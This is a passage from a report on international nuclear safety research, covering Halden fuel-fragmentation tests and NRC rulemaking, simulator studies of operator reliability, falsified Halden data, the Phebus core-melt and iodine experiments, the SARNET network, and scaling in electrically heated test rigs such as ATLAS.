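- **Heating:** The heater warmed the rod evenly from all sides, which encourages a large balloon. In a real assembly, rods heat unevenly and get in each other's way as they swell.
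- **Gas:** The short rod had about as much gas as a full-length one, and the gas was close to the balloon. It could therefore push harder on the broken fuel than it would in a rod four metres long.

Most of this was deliberate. The designers did not scale the gas down with the rod's length, because the pressure would then have dropped as soon as the cladding began to swell, and there might have been no large balloon to study. They also chose a starting pressure that would make the balloon as big as possible.

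These objections are strong reasons not to use the 19 centimetres as a forecast, but weaker reasons to dismiss the effect, because the specialists thought each condition needed for such a large balloon could occur in a real rod. The Nuclear Energy Agency report also argues that an extreme test is useful because engineers can interpolate from it to milder conditions, which is safer than extrapolating to harsher ones. But it acknowledges that fuel may change abruptly once burnup passes some threshold. The outcome can also be sensitive to where the rod is hottest. In the IFA-650.5 test, moving the hottest part by about 10 centimetres was enough to prevent a large balloon. Tests at intermediate burnups were therefore essential, and the specialists recommended some at around 60 to 70.

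Their report concluded that regulators could not ignore the results, but that at burnups up to 60–65 any loss of fuel would probably be minimal. Wolfgang Wiesenack of the Halden project drafted it, and the contributors included EDF and the fuel maker Areva. The laboratory and the industry therefore both helped judge results that mattered to them.

### From the test to a rule

Researchers had seen fuel crumble in earlier accident tests but had made little effort to measure it. A test at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States had lost about one pellet's worth of fuel. The 2006 result changed the direction of loss-of-coolant research around the world, according to *Interpretation of Research on Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal at High Burnup* (Bales, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a paper by NRC research staff.

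The NRC paid for six tests at the Studsvik laboratory in Sweden between 2009 and 2011. These heated the fuel in a furnace, whereas Halden had heated it partly from within by nuclear fission. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2016), they confirmed the Halden findings. Raynaud, of the NRC, then reviewed more than 90 loss-of-coolant tests from eight programmes over 35 years. The NRC concluded that it could not rule out the loss of fuel in an accident, but in 2015 it decided that existing burnup limits made immediate action unnecessary.

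American companies now want to raise those limits. Bales and colleagues used more than 35 tests at Halden and elsewhere to set cautious thresholds for the staff who will review the companies' applications. They put the start of fine fragmentation at a burnup of about 55, and advised reviewers to assume that all fuel above this level could escape from a burst rod wherever the cladding has swollen by more than 3%. Fuel also releases gas as it heats up, which can burst the cladding sooner. In one Halden test, the fuel released 18.6% of its fission gas even though the rod did not burst.

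The figure of 55 is uncertain because nobody had measured the size of fragments at burnups between 45 and 60, so the NRC staff extrapolated from tests above 60. Still, it means that fuel can start to break into fine fragments within the current American limit. The specialists' reassurance in 2010 therefore seems slightly too optimistic, although fuel can fragment without leaving the rod.

Ralph Meyer, who had retired from the NRC, petitioned the agency in 2022 to change its rule. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, Meyer (2024) argues that the limits on temperature and oxidation are meant to stop brittle cladding from breaking and losing its fuel, but that cladding that has ballooned and burst already has a hole in it. In the petition, he proposed limiting the number of burst rods instead, to 1% of the core in a small-break accident and 10% in a large one. Wiesenack,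 who had drafted the 2010 report, joined him in one submission. Two reactor suppliers and two industry groups opposed the petition.

The NRC rejected it in July 2025. The agency's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) accepts that NRC limits do not prevent fuel from escaping through burst cladding at higher burnups. It estimates that a large break could scatter 1 to 3% of the core's fuel at the burnups the NRC now allows, or one to three tonnes in a core with 100 tonnes of fuel. The NRC calls this a limited amount that would not threaten cooling on a large scale, and says its estimate uses cautious assumptions.

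Meyer was right about the gap in the rule, but he had based the 1% and 10% figures on engineering judgement, and the NRC had good reason to want more evidence. The NRC's position also has a gap, since the agency says the effect of scattered fuel on long-term cooling needs more research.

A year later the agency proposed new requirements on the escape of fuel as part of a much larger revision of its licensing rules. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* links these requirements to plans for more highly enriched fuel and higher burnups. The proposal was open for comment until 31 August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, gave 23 November as the target for publishing the final rule. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline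 Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major one completed in the same round of reforms. More than 20 years after the 2006 test was planned, its main effect had been on research and on how the NRC reviews applications, and the United States had not yet adopted a binding requirement.

### Crews in the simulator

The other half of Halden's programme studied how people run a plant. Its main facility was HAMMLAB, a simulator in which a computer model of a power station drives control-room displays. Researchers can simulate an accident, record what the crew sees and does, and repeat it with another crew.

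Such experiments can be used to check human reliability analysis (HRA), the methods safety analysts use to estimate how likely operators are to make a mistake. These estimates go into calculations of a plant's overall risk, but real accidents are too rare to test them against. The International HRA Empirical Study, whose results the NRC published between 2009 and 2014, therefore compared the methods' predictions with the behaviour of crews at Halden.

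In the main experiment, 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator. Such a leak lets radioactive water from the reactor into the separate steam circuit, from which it can escape outdoors. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. Every crew faced an easier version and a harder one, in which a steam pipe broke at the same time and the usual radiation alarms were missing.

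About a dozen teams of analysts received descriptions of the accidents, the plant's procedures and the crews' training. Before seeing any results, they estimated the chance of failure for each important action and said what would make it difficult. A separate group compared their answers with the recordings.

| Task | Time allowed | Crews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator, easier version | 20 minutes | 1 of 14 |
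| Isolate the leaking steam generator, harder version | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |
| Block a leaking relief valve that the display shows as closed | 5 minutes | 7 of 7 |
| Block a leaking relief valve that the display shows as open | 5 minutes | 0 of 7 |

The crews had similar training and the same procedures, so the contrast between the two valve tasks is good evidence that a misleading display can cause competent operators to fail. The analysts' estimates for a single action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and many were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. No method was clearly the best, and teams using the same method sometimes disagreed, so the estimates depended on the analyst as well as the method.

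The study had far too few crews to check the low probabilities that risk calculations often use. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below one in a thousand, at the same confidence level, would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The study could still test whether analysts recognised which tasks were hard, and why. Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong and know that nobody will get hurt.

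This research did not need the reactor, and IFE has continued it since 2021 as the Halden Human-Technology-Organisation Project, a separate NEA joint project. The project still uses simulator experiments to study how operators perform, and it also covers digital control rooms, automation and how organisations adopt new technology.

### Falsified tests for individual customers

In spring 2019, employees told IFE's management about possible misconduct in fuel tests from decades earlier. IFE hired outside investigators, and its *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* confirms their findings. In five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003, staff had changed data or the test design in breach of IFE's procedures and the customer's specifications, and had hidden the changes. All five projects were private contracts outside the joint programme.

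Sneve (2020), an official at the Norwegian nuclear regulator DSA, sent the NRC the investigators' summary and IFE's account of a suspected case of misconduct from 1994–1997. An American customer wanted to know what happens to fuel when water seeps into a rod through a tiny crack. The design called for special valves within 50 millimetres of the fuel, but these failed within weeks. For the replacement test, staff allegedly used ordinary valves about 16 metres away, which made the experiment useless for its purpose, and drew up two sets of plans, one for the customer. At that stage, the investigators thought misconduct more likely than not.

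They concluded that staff had typically made such changes when a test missed its specification or when fixing a problem risked a delay, and that one person had played a central part. They also confirmed problems with temperature data, but not the claims that staff had misreported neutron levels.

Bellona (2020), a Norwegian environmental group, feared that reactor operators around the world had relied on false data. Three of the four customers told the investigators that the misconduct had not affected safety at their plants. The fourth neither confirmed nor denied this. Outsiders could not easily check these answers because IFE did not name the customers. The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad tried to trace the American customer, and its article *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA* (2022) describes very long waits for answers from foreign authorities.

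DSA found six breaches of the rules, including a weak safety culture and a failure to report an incident in 1997. It told IFE to keep the affected results out of further research. IFE had already reported the case to Norway's economic-crime authority (DSA 2020), and DSA later reported it too.

The investigators found no irregularities in the joint Halden project, but they did not check every experiment. Their findings are reassuring but do not fully support IFE's statement that the investigation established that there were none. They interviewed staff, searched emails and files, and had technical experts check a sample of joint experiments that used similar methods to the falsified ones. IFE had also approved the investigators' methods, although DSA supervised the work and considered it sound.

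Members of a shared project see more of an experiment than a private customer does, but they still depend on the laboratory for the original measurements. Staff at Halden hid the changes even from colleagues, so a committee of foreign members might well have missed them too. Confirmation by a second laboratory offers better protection. Studsvik, for example, used different equipment and found the same effect as the 2006 fuel test. Many other Halden results are harder to check, since few reactors could repeat the measurements and the original fuel may no longer exist.

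## Core-melt experiments: Phebus and the SARNET network

LOFT's last test showed how a small core breaks up as it overheats. The Phebus fission product programme at Cadarache, in southern France, also tracked radioactive material from melting fuel through a model of the reactor's pipes and into a model containment. France ran five tests between 1993 and 2004 with money and staff from other countries. Many of the laboratories that analysed the results later joined SARNET, a European network whose members share research plans, data and a computer code rather than a reactor.

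### From fuel to containment in one experiment

In the late 1980s, French researchers were finishing an earlier series of fuel-damage tests in the Phebus reactor. Jones, Zeyen and Sangiorgi (2015), in *Consolidated Interpretation Report*, recall that France then had to decide what to do with the reactor and its specialists. It decided to use them to study a new safety question, which was how much radioactive material stays in the pipes and how much reaches the containment when a core melts. The French particularly wanted to know whether steam generator tubes could trap the material.

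Money was the main obstacle, because the reactor needed refurbishing and the tests needed a new laboratory. The European Commission signed an agreement in 1988, and its Joint Research Centre became the leading foreign partner. Bottomley, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *Annals of Nuclear Energy*, list the other partners as France's EDF, the NRC, and organisations from Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. The foreign partners helped pay for the tests in return for the data.

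France's technical support organisation, IRSN, managed Phebus under its own agreements with the partners, not as an NEA joint project, and the CEA operated the reactor. But the partners influenced the programme. The Joint Research Centre helped choose the tests and sent staff to Cadarache.

The reactor could produce up to 38 megawatts of heat. A sealed cell in the middle of its core held about 20 fuel rods, each one metre long, around a neutron-absorbing control rod. A pipe led from the cell to a sealed chamber in the next building. There, a single upside-down U-shaped tube represented the steam generator, and a 10-cubic-metre steel tank represented the containment. The tank had painted surfaces and a pool of water at the bottom, called the sump. *The Phebus Fission Product and Source Term International Programmes* (Clément and Zeyen, 2005) gives the scale as roughly 1/5000 of a French 900-megawatt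 plant.

For most tests, the operators first ran the reactor for a week or more to build up short-lived fission products such as iodine-131, which decay while used fuel is in storage. They then shut it down, drained the water from the cell, blew in steam from below and raised the reactor's power until the fuel began to melt. In the second test, heating took just under five hours. The steam carried whatever escaped from the fuel through a pipe kept at 700 °C, then through the steam generator tube, whose wall was at 150 °C, and into the tank. Instruments measured the material there for several days.

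| Test | Date | Fuel (burnup in megawatt-days per kilogram) | Control rod | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPT0 | 2 December 1993 | Fresh, irradiated for nine days | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plenty of steam, acidic sump |
| FPT1 | 26 July 1996 | Used, about 23 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plenty of steam, acidic sump |
| FPT4 | 22 July 1999 | Used, 38, in fragments | None | Bed of fuel and cladding debris heated until it melted; no model containment |
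| FPT2 | 12 October 2000 | Used, about 32 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Little steam, boric acid added, alkaline sump |
| FPT3 | 18 November 2004 | Used, about 24 | Boron carbide | Little steam, acidic sump |

Between tests, the staff spent about two years decontaminating the circuits and replacing parts of them. The partners had planned six tests, but the sixth never took place.

### Fuel that collapsed early

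When cladding is hot enough, its reaction with steam produces heat faster than the heat can escape, and the temperature runs away. In FPT0, this runaway was more violent than analysts had calculated beforehand. They still could not reproduce it with their codes after entering the actual test conditions.

The mistake was in the codes' rule for when the reaction stops. A shell of oxide forms on the outside of the cladding and holds in the molten metal beneath. The reaction dies down once the shell breaks and the metal flows away. The codes used the temperature and the thickness of the oxide to estimate when the shell would break. With a revised rule, they calculated the right amount of hydrogen for FPT0, FPT1 and FPT2, although analysts already knew the results when they revised it.

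The Phebus fuel rods also lost their shape and began turning into a molten pool at about 2,330 °C, give or take 200 degrees, well below the roughly 2,830 °C at which pure uranium dioxide melts. Clément and Zeyen attribute this mainly to reactions between the fuel and the metals around it, perhaps helped by swelling and cracking. A core that collapses at a lower temperature spends less time as separate rods, which water and steam can cool fairly easily.

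Analysts could reproduce the final state of the fuel by lowering the temperature at which their codes let it collapse. In *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*, Clément, Haste and colleagues compared calculations of FPT1 by 33 organisations using 15 codes. They warn that a temperature chosen to fit this test may not suit every plant, and recommend trying a range. A later comparison on FPT3 supported this advice, because no code accurately reproduced the final state of the fuel when analysts used the temperature at which material had first moved. The experiments showed that the original collapse temperature was wrong but did not establish a single value to replace it.

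### What the steam carried

By the end of the hot pipe, most elements were travelling as an aerosol, a cloud of fine particles in the gas. A typical particle was a clump of fission products, control-rod metals and material from the fuel and cladding. Codes could therefore simplify the calculation by treating most of the released elements as moving together. The main exceptions were iodine, caesium and cadmium, which were at least partly vapour.

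The steam generator tube caught about 15% of the aerosol passing through it. The codes predicted about 30%, although the tube had a simple shape and the same models had worked well in earlier experiments. Jones and colleagues report a widespread view that the particles settled as calculated but the flow then blew many of them off again. When staff flushed the FPT0 circuit after the test, about a quarter of the deposit came loose. But standard models predict no such loss at those flow speeds, and the discrepancy was still unexplained in 2015. The answer to France's original question was clearer: a steam generator is not a very useful trap, because the tube would reduce the material reaching the containment by only 15 to 30% and some of the deposit could escape later.

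The correction about caesium was more important. Older accident studies assumed that caesium left the fuel as caesium hydroxide, which is fairly volatile. According to NRC's *Findings and Use of Results from Phébus-FP Tests*, it leaves as caesium molybdate, a compound with another fission product, molybdenum. Caesium molybdate condenses more readily on pipes, so less caesium should reach the containment. Jones and colleagues are more cautious, because no instrument in the first two tests identified the compounds in the circuit. The evidence for molybdate comes from calculations that agree with where the caesium settled. The thermometers' protective sheaths also complicated the results by giving off rhenium, which can bind caesium in the same way as molybdenum and would not be present in a power station.

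After the reactor shut down in FPT1, about a quarter of the caesium that had settled in the hot pipework moved on to the steam generator. Caesium on the pipes of a damaged plant could therefore reach the containment late in an accident, when operators might think the worst was over.

### Iodine in the air

Iodine accounts for most of the short-term radiation risk in a severe accident. Before Phebus, specialists generally expected more than 95% of it to leave the fuel as caesium iodide, which would form particles in the containment that settle and dissolve in the sump. Iodine gas is harder to deal with because it does not settle, and the filters on French containment vents retain very little of it in organic form (combined with carbon).

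In FPT0 and FPT1, iodine gas appeared in the tank while the fuel was still breaking up, and at first it made up a relatively large share of the iodine. In the later stages, about 2% of the iodine entering the steam generator tube came out as gas in FPT0, and about 0.2% in FPT1. None of the codes in the FPT1 comparison predicted the iodine gas.

The most likely explanation is that the iodine did not have time to react completely. If molybdenum combines with the caesium, the iodine has to combine with something else, and cadmium from the control rod is the main candidate. But the gas cools quickly in the steam generator tube, which may slow the reactions before all the iodine has reacted. This fits the difference between the two tests, because FPT0 used almost fresh fuel, so its fission products were more dilute and would have reacted more slowly.

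In FPT3, by contrast, most of the iodine in the tank's atmosphere was gas until the operators sealed the tank off from the circuit. Much of this gas then quickly stuck to the painted surfaces. The test used a boron carbide control rod, which contained no cadmium, indium or silver. Boiling-water reactors, many Russian designs and the newest French reactors also use boron carbide, so an estimate of iodine gas based on the earlier tests could be far too low for them.

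In the tests with silver control rods, silver reached the sump and reacted with the dissolved iodine to form solids. This kept iodine in the water even under acidic conditions, which normally drive it into the air. Plants with such rods would benefit from this effect, but some iodine gas remained in the tank. Its concentration fell steeply and then levelled off. In FPT0 and FPT1 it averaged between 0.05 and 0.1% of the iodine in the fuel. The NRC reports that such steady levels lasted for up to four days.

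The sump was probably not the source. The iodine concentration in the air reached a steady level whether the water was acidic or alkaline. It fell when the operators made the sump evaporate and rose when they made steam condense into it, the opposite of what should have happened if iodine had been escaping from the water. Researchers therefore suspected the paint, which absorbs iodine and, under radiation, releases it again as gas. The gas breaks down into extremely fine particles, which drift back to the painted surfaces and start the cycle again.

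Older models treated the sump as the only lasting source of iodine gas. Plants add chemicals to keep the sump water alkaline, but these can also react with loose insulation and produce solids that clog the strainers protecting the emergency pumps. If paint is a more important source of iodine gas than the sump, the chemicals may be doing less good than engineers assumed. The NRC raised this possibility but noted that nobody had tested how the debris would behave in a sump without the chemicals.

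### Taking the accident apart

Replacing the control rod in FPT3 both removed silver, indium and cadmium and added boron and carbon. The test alone cannot show whether the iodine stayed gaseous because it had no cadmium to combine with or because boron compounds changed the chemistry. FPT2 differed from FPT1 in its steam supply, burnup, boric acid and sump. Researchers could not vary these factors one at a time because each test took years to prepare.

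The model containment also differed from a real one in its ratio of surface area to volume, and possibly in its paint. It had no electric cables, which in a real containment can break down during an accident and give off compounds that compete in the iodine reactions. The NRC therefore could not tell whether its new understanding of iodine would raise or lower the estimated source term of a real plant.

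*The objectives of the Phébus FP experimental programme and main findings* (2013) explains why researchers need both large and small experiments. Experiments on single processes rely on the assumption that their effects can be added together, and they cannot reveal a process that everyone has overlooked. A large integral test can reveal what is missing, but often cannot determine a model's parameters accurately enough. IRSN, CEA and EDF therefore set up the International Source Term Programme, a set of smaller experiments organised in the same way as Phebus. The NEA's Behaviour of Iodine Project, in Canada, studied some of the same questions.

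| Experiment | Effect studied |
|---|---|
| CHIP | Iodine reactions in hot pipes |
| EPICUR | Iodine in water and on paint under radiation |
| BECARRE | Boron carbide reacting with steel and steam |
| MOZART | Cladding reacting with air |
| VERDON | Fission products escaping from used fuel |
| Behaviour of Iodine Project | Absorption of iodine by paint, metal and insulation |

The EPICUR experiments gave much more direct evidence than Phebus could that radiation drives iodine out of paint. Researchers loaded painted samples with iodine and exposed them to a cobalt-60 radiation source, usually for eight hours. The samples released iodine as gas until the irradiation stopped. The Canadian project measured how paint absorbs iodine. It found that the amount of steam in the air affected absorption as much as temperature did, and that dissolved iodide hardly entered the paint unless it was first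 converted to molecular iodine. It also tested an American paint alongside the French one. The NRC still thought the experiments had paid too little attention to old paint and to differences in radiation dose. A later NEA project at Cadarache, Source Term Evaluation and Mitigation, continued the iodine work and added ruthenium, a metal that had worried specialists because fuel exposed to air may release 10 to 50 times as much of it as fuel exposed only to steam.

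Regulators started using the results before these questions were settled. The NRC changed its accident code, MELCOR, so that fuel collapses differently, caesium leaves the fuel as molybdate, and more tellurium escapes. The new form of caesium tends to reduce the source term, while the extra tellurium increases it. In some accidents the damaged core also stays in the vessel longer, which gives volatile material more time to escape. French studies that drew on Phebus found that the expected release of organic iodine was about the same as before for 900-megawatt plants, but two or three times higher for larger ones.

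### The end of the reactor

*The PHEBUS Facility and Related Studies* (Belpomo, Cabrillat and Dousson, 2005) explains that the programme became more expensive as it went on. Each time workers dismantled the circuits, they contaminated the sealed chamber again, which made it harder to enter. IRSN had defined a follow-on programme of four tests for 2007–2012, and experts met in Madrid in November 2003 to discuss it as a possible NEA project, but it did not attract enough international funding. For the two loss-of-coolant accident tests, potential partners also preferred to wait for the results of cheaper single-rod experiments.

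The three CEA authors suggested other uses for the reactor, from materials research to training, but the Joint Research Centre now describes the facility as dismantled. Like LOFT, Phebus had attracted partners for a programme but not for the facility's long-term upkeep. Researchers still use its data. Mician, Cerny and colleagues (2024) used them to examine two current codes in *Assessing the Phebus FPT-1 experiment*, and MUSA, a European project on uncertainty, also reused them.

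Phebus had also got laboratories used to working together. Groups called interpretation circles predicted the tests, compared their calculations with the results and argued about the differences. Membership was voluntary. The circle on the circuit and containment had more than 40 active members at its height and usually met twice a year. The circles recorded much of what they learned in minutes and internal reports. The Joint Research Centre later began compiling summaries because it feared this knowledge would be lost.

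### SARNET: sharing without a common facility

SARNET, the Severe Accident Research Network, began in April 2004. Its members shared results, a computer code, some experiments and a list of priorities, but kept their own laboratories and most of their own budgets. SARNET grew out of EURSAFE, a two-year project to rank research needs and design a network. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists €400,000 for EURSAFE from the European Commission and about €113,000 from the partners.

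The European Commission also paid part of the cost of SARNET, and IRSN co-ordinated it. *Trends in severe accident research in Europe* (Van Dorsselaere, Brechignac and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first phase ran until September 2008 and had 52 partners from 21 countries. The second, from April 2009 to March 2013, had 47 partners from 24 countries, including a few from North America and Asia. About 250 researchers and 30 doctoral students took part in this phase, but their work amounted to only 40 full-time jobs, or about a seventh of each person's time on average. The network was a fairly small addition to national research, which helps explain why so many organisations could join.

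To set priorities, a group of experts considered how much each open question mattered in an accident and how little was known about it. They picked out 20 issues for work from 2009 onwards. The network then cut its research groups from ten to five and concentrated on six subjects:

- cooling a damaged core
- molten fuel attacking concrete
- molten fuel falling into water
- hydrogen mixing and burning in the containment
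- the effect of air on the source term
- iodine chemistry

The experts revisited the ranking as results came in, and again after the Fukushima accidents of 2011. Such a ranking costs little and can stop several countries from paying for similar experiments. However, it covers only gaps that somebody has noticed, and Phebus had found iodine gas that the models did not predict.

### One code for many laboratories

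SARNET's members put much of what they learned into ASTEC, a code that simulates a severe accident from the first loss of cooling to the release of radioactive material. IRSN and its German counterpart GRS develop it together. During the second phase, they gave successive versions to 27 partners, trained new users and added models from the network's research. Partners checked the code against more than 50 experiments, including FPT1, FPT3 and LOFT's LP-FP-2.

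According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the second phase, ASTEC was good at calculating the early damage to a core, the release of fission products from solid fuel and the behaviour of aerosols in the containment. It was much worse at calculating what happens when water returns to a badly damaged core, and greatly underestimated the burst of hydrogen this produces. All comparable codes had the same problem. LOFT had demonstrated the effect in 1985, but nearly three decades later the codes still could not calculate it properly. ASTEC also could not yet fully model core damage in boiling-water reactors, the type that melted at Fukushima.

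The summary describes ASTEC as a welcome alternative to American technology. A second family of codes is useful to everyone, since agreement between MELCOR and ASTEC is better evidence than agreement between two users of MELCOR. But if most European laboratories rely on the same models, they may share the same mistakes, and comparing their results will not reveal them.

The network also built a database with results from 265 experiments in 43 facilities. Over its two phases, it held six courses, each for 40 to 100 students and young researchers, and produced a 750-page textbook. It also arranged 52 stays at partner laboratories, averaging about three months. For a country with no large rig of its own, these stays may have been as valuable as access to one.

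### After the EU grant

When the grant ended in March 2013, SARNET became part of NUGENIA, a European association for research on existing and new reactors. The rankings, courses and conferences continued. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues, most of whom worked for organisations that had run the network, conclude that research organisations were so willing to co-operate that they needed "only a minimal incentive". Their list of later projects only partly supports this. Of eight major projects on molten fuel and the source term, five had EU money and members paid for the other three. One of those three was a review of existing knowledge, and another mainly added calculations to an experiment in an EU-funded project. Apparently, laboratories will keep meeting and comparing results without a grant, but they usually need one for new experiments.

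One of the EU projects studied whether operators could keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel by cooling the vessel from outside. For large reactors, the partners' models gave peak heat flows through the vessel wall from about 0.5 to more than 3 megawatts per square metre. Anything well above 1 would seriously threaten the vessel. The models differed mainly in how they arranged the layers of molten metal and oxide, so the safety case for this strategy depended on an arrangement that experiments had not yet established.

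By October 2025, the severe-accident work of NUGENIA, now part of the Sustainable Nuclear Energy Technology Platform (SNETP), consisted of five projects. SNETP (2025) reports that one of them, AMHYCO, was finishing its study of hydrogen and carbon monoxide in the containment. It had shown that recombiners, which remove these gases without a power supply, work effectively, and it had produced new formulas for calculating how the gases burn. Another project, SOCRATES, was still planning experiments on the contaminated water that remains after an accident, a problem that Fukushima had made obvious.

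Smaller rigs have taken over from Phebus. SEAKNOT, another of the five projects, lists the facilities. Its *Source term & Fission products* includes EPICUR, VERDON and CRACOUCASS, a CEA rig for studying how settled caesium evaporates again. SEAKNOT's *European Severe Accident experimental platforms currently operating* dates CRACOUCASS to 2023 and lists a new CEA platform for 2028. VERDON opened in 2011, although its first tests had been planned for 2008–2009.

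## Electrically heated models of cooling systems: ROSA, PKL and ATLAS

Phebus and the last LOFT tests needed real fuel because their operators wanted to know how it melts and what it releases. For most accidents, whether enough water reaches the core to keep it cool is an earlier and more important question. Engineers can study this using metal rods with electric heaters inside instead of fuel. Much of the NEA's joint work on cooling circuits has used three test rigs of this kind. The Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) hosted the ROSA projects. PKL was Framatome's rig in Erlangen, Germany. ATLAS belongs to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

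### Heaters instead of fuel

Staff can work beside an electrically heated rig, change a pipe and run another test without waiting for radiation to fade. If the rods get too hot, the operators can cut the current and reuse the core. The rig also has plenty of room for instruments. KAERI attached 264 thermometers to 44 of the 390 heater rods in ATLAS.

These tests are cheap by nuclear standards. LOFT cost about $50 million a year, whereas NEA figures put the PKL-2 project at about €1 million a year and the ROSA projects at about $1 million. The project budgets may not include everything the hosts spend on their rigs, but that could not explain the whole difference.

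Electrically heated models do not reproduce the behaviour of nuclear fuel. Heater rods do not balloon, burst or release gas, and they have no chain reaction that could die away or restart. Engineers also have to decide in advance how much heat the rods will produce at each moment. NEA's *ATLAS ISP-50 Final Integration Report* (2012), on a test of a broken emergency-cooling pipe, describes how KAERI used a system code called MARS to calculate the accident in the full-size plant, then scaled the results down and programmed them into the rig's controls.

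A code therefore helped to set up a test meant to check codes. This is not a serious problem for the heating power, because physicists know decay heat well and KAERI raised the standard curve by 20%. It matters more for conditions that depend on how the accident unfolds.

The rigs copy different plants, and not in the same way:

| | LSTF | PKL | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the plant copied | 1,100 MW | 1,300 MW | 1,400 MW |
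| Height | Full | Full | Half |
| Volume | 1/48 | 1/145 | 1/288 |
| Steam generators | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pressure | Full, about 155 bar | Up to about 45 bar | Full, about 155 bar |
| Maximum heating power | 10 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.1 MW |

None of the three facilities can reproduce a plant at full power. Their heaters supply only 10 to 14% of scaled full power, which is enough to simulate decay heat. A typical test therefore leaves out the first moments of an accident, before the reactor's power has fallen to a level the heaters can match.

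### The rules for a half-height model

For a full-height rig, engineers divide the plant's volume, power and flow by the same number, and a simulated accident unfolds at the same speed as it would in the plant. ATLAS needs different scaling rules because it is half as tall as the APR1400, the Korean pressurised-water reactor it represents. Its main pipes have a twelfth of the plant's diameter, and therefore 1/144 of the cross-section. With half the height, the volume is 1/288 of the plant's.

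Once the pumps stop, water circulates because the hot water in the core is less dense than the cooler water outside it. The driving pressure is proportional to this difference in density and to the height of the circuit, while the resistance is roughly proportional to the square of the water's speed. ATLAS is half the plant's height but uses water at the same pressure and temperatures, so the density difference is the same and the driving pressure is half. The water's speed is therefore about 0.71 times that in the plant, the square root of one half.

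The water has half as far to go at 0.71 times the speed, so each trip takes 0.71 times as long. A stone dropped from half the height reaches the ground in the same fraction of the time. Finally, the water should warm up by the same number of degrees on its way through the core, so the power has to shrink by as much as the flow does. With *h* for the height ratio and *a* for the area ratio, the rules are:

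| Quantity | Rule | Value for ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | *a* × *h* | 1/288 |
| Speed of the water | √*h* | 0.71 |
| Time | *h* ÷ √*h* = √*h* | 0.71 |
| Flow | *a* × √*h* | 1/204 |
| Power | *a* × √*h* | 1/204 |
| Power per litre | 1 ÷ √*h* | 1.41 |

The power per litre is 41% too high, but it is applied for only 71% as long, so each litre receives the right amount of energy.

The numbers in the ISP-50 report fit these rules. An APR1400 produces about 4,000 megawatts of heat, and eight per cent of that, divided by 204, is 1.57 megawatts. The test began at 1.56 megawatts, not counting heat losses. The emergency tanks started to discharge 468 seconds after the break, equivalent to about 11 minutes in the plant.

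The break is scaled differently from the pipes. Water escaping at high pressure leaves at a speed that depends on its pressure and temperature, not on the height of the plant, so it does not slow to 0.71 of its speed in the plant. To get 1/204 of the flow, the hole needs 1/204 of the area of the break in the plant, whereas the pipes have 1/144 of the area of the plant's pipes.

Choi, Song and Baek, three KAERI researchers, recall a lot of debate about ATLAS's height before the institute chose half the plant's height. A full-height rig of the same volume would have needed pipes one-seventeenth as wide as the plant's. ATLAS's wider pipes have less wall per litre and less friction. Its vessel is also wider, which allowed the designers to reproduce the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap through which cold water flows to the bottom of the core. This was important for the APR1400 because its emergency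 water enters the downcomer directly and the flow around the ring can be uneven.

### What the model distorts

ATLAS and PKL each have about 12 times as much pipe wall per litre of water as a full-size plant, and LSTF has about seven times as much. Thick insulation cannot make up for the extra heat loss this causes. At the start of the ISP-50 test, the main circuit of ATLAS was losing about 83 kilowatts to the room, or 5% of the simulated core power. KAERI raised the heater power by the same amount and adjusted this addition as the rig cooled. This replaced the total heat lost from the main circuit, but the extra heat entered at the core while the loss occurred all over the circuit. The two steam generators lost about another 57 kilowatts, which the heaters did not replace, so calculations of the test have to include that loss.

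Steam at PKL's pressure of 45 bar is much less dense than at a reactor's 155 bar, so PKL is a poor model for the early part of an accident, while the circuit is still near full pressure. It suits the later stages, when the pressure has fallen, and accidents that begin while a plant is shut down.

Other distortions are harder to remove because some things do not shrink with the rig. Bubbles and droplets stay about the same size in a narrow pipe. In a half-height rig, the water moves more slowly than in the plant but bubbles rise through it just as fast, so steam and water may separate more easily.

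Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016), in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling*, regard some distortion as inevitable because a rig cannot match all the relevant ratios of the plant at once. Designers usually preserve the ratios that govern the dominant process in the accident, but that process may change from one phase to the next. A rig designed to reproduce slow circulation can therefore distort the violent outflow that came before it. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to say how much distortion is acceptable, and this is the weakest point in any argument that applies results from a rig to a plant.

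### Water that has lost its boron

PKL's best-known tests dealt with the possibility of a reactor starting up again during an accident. Pressurised-water reactors have boric acid in their cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons and holds back the chain reaction. A small break in the cooling circuit may let out so much water that circulation stops. The water left in the core then boils, and the steam condenses in the steam generators. The boron stays in the core, so the condensate contains almost none. This condensate runs down into the loop seal, a U-shaped section of pipe between the steam generator and the pump.

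When the emergency pumps have refilled the circuit and the water begins to circulate again, the flow may push a slug of nearly pure water into the core. The lack of boron in this water could allow the chain reaction to restart.

Four tests in the SETH project examined how much of this water could collect and where it would go. The operators put boric acid in the rig, measured its concentration and cooled the steam generators by 100 °C an hour. They found that a slug could be no larger than the volume of the loop seal plus part of the pipe above it. When circulation resumed, distinct slugs reached the vessel only from loops that were not receiving emergency water. In the other loops, the emergency water, which contains boron, probably mixed with the condensate.

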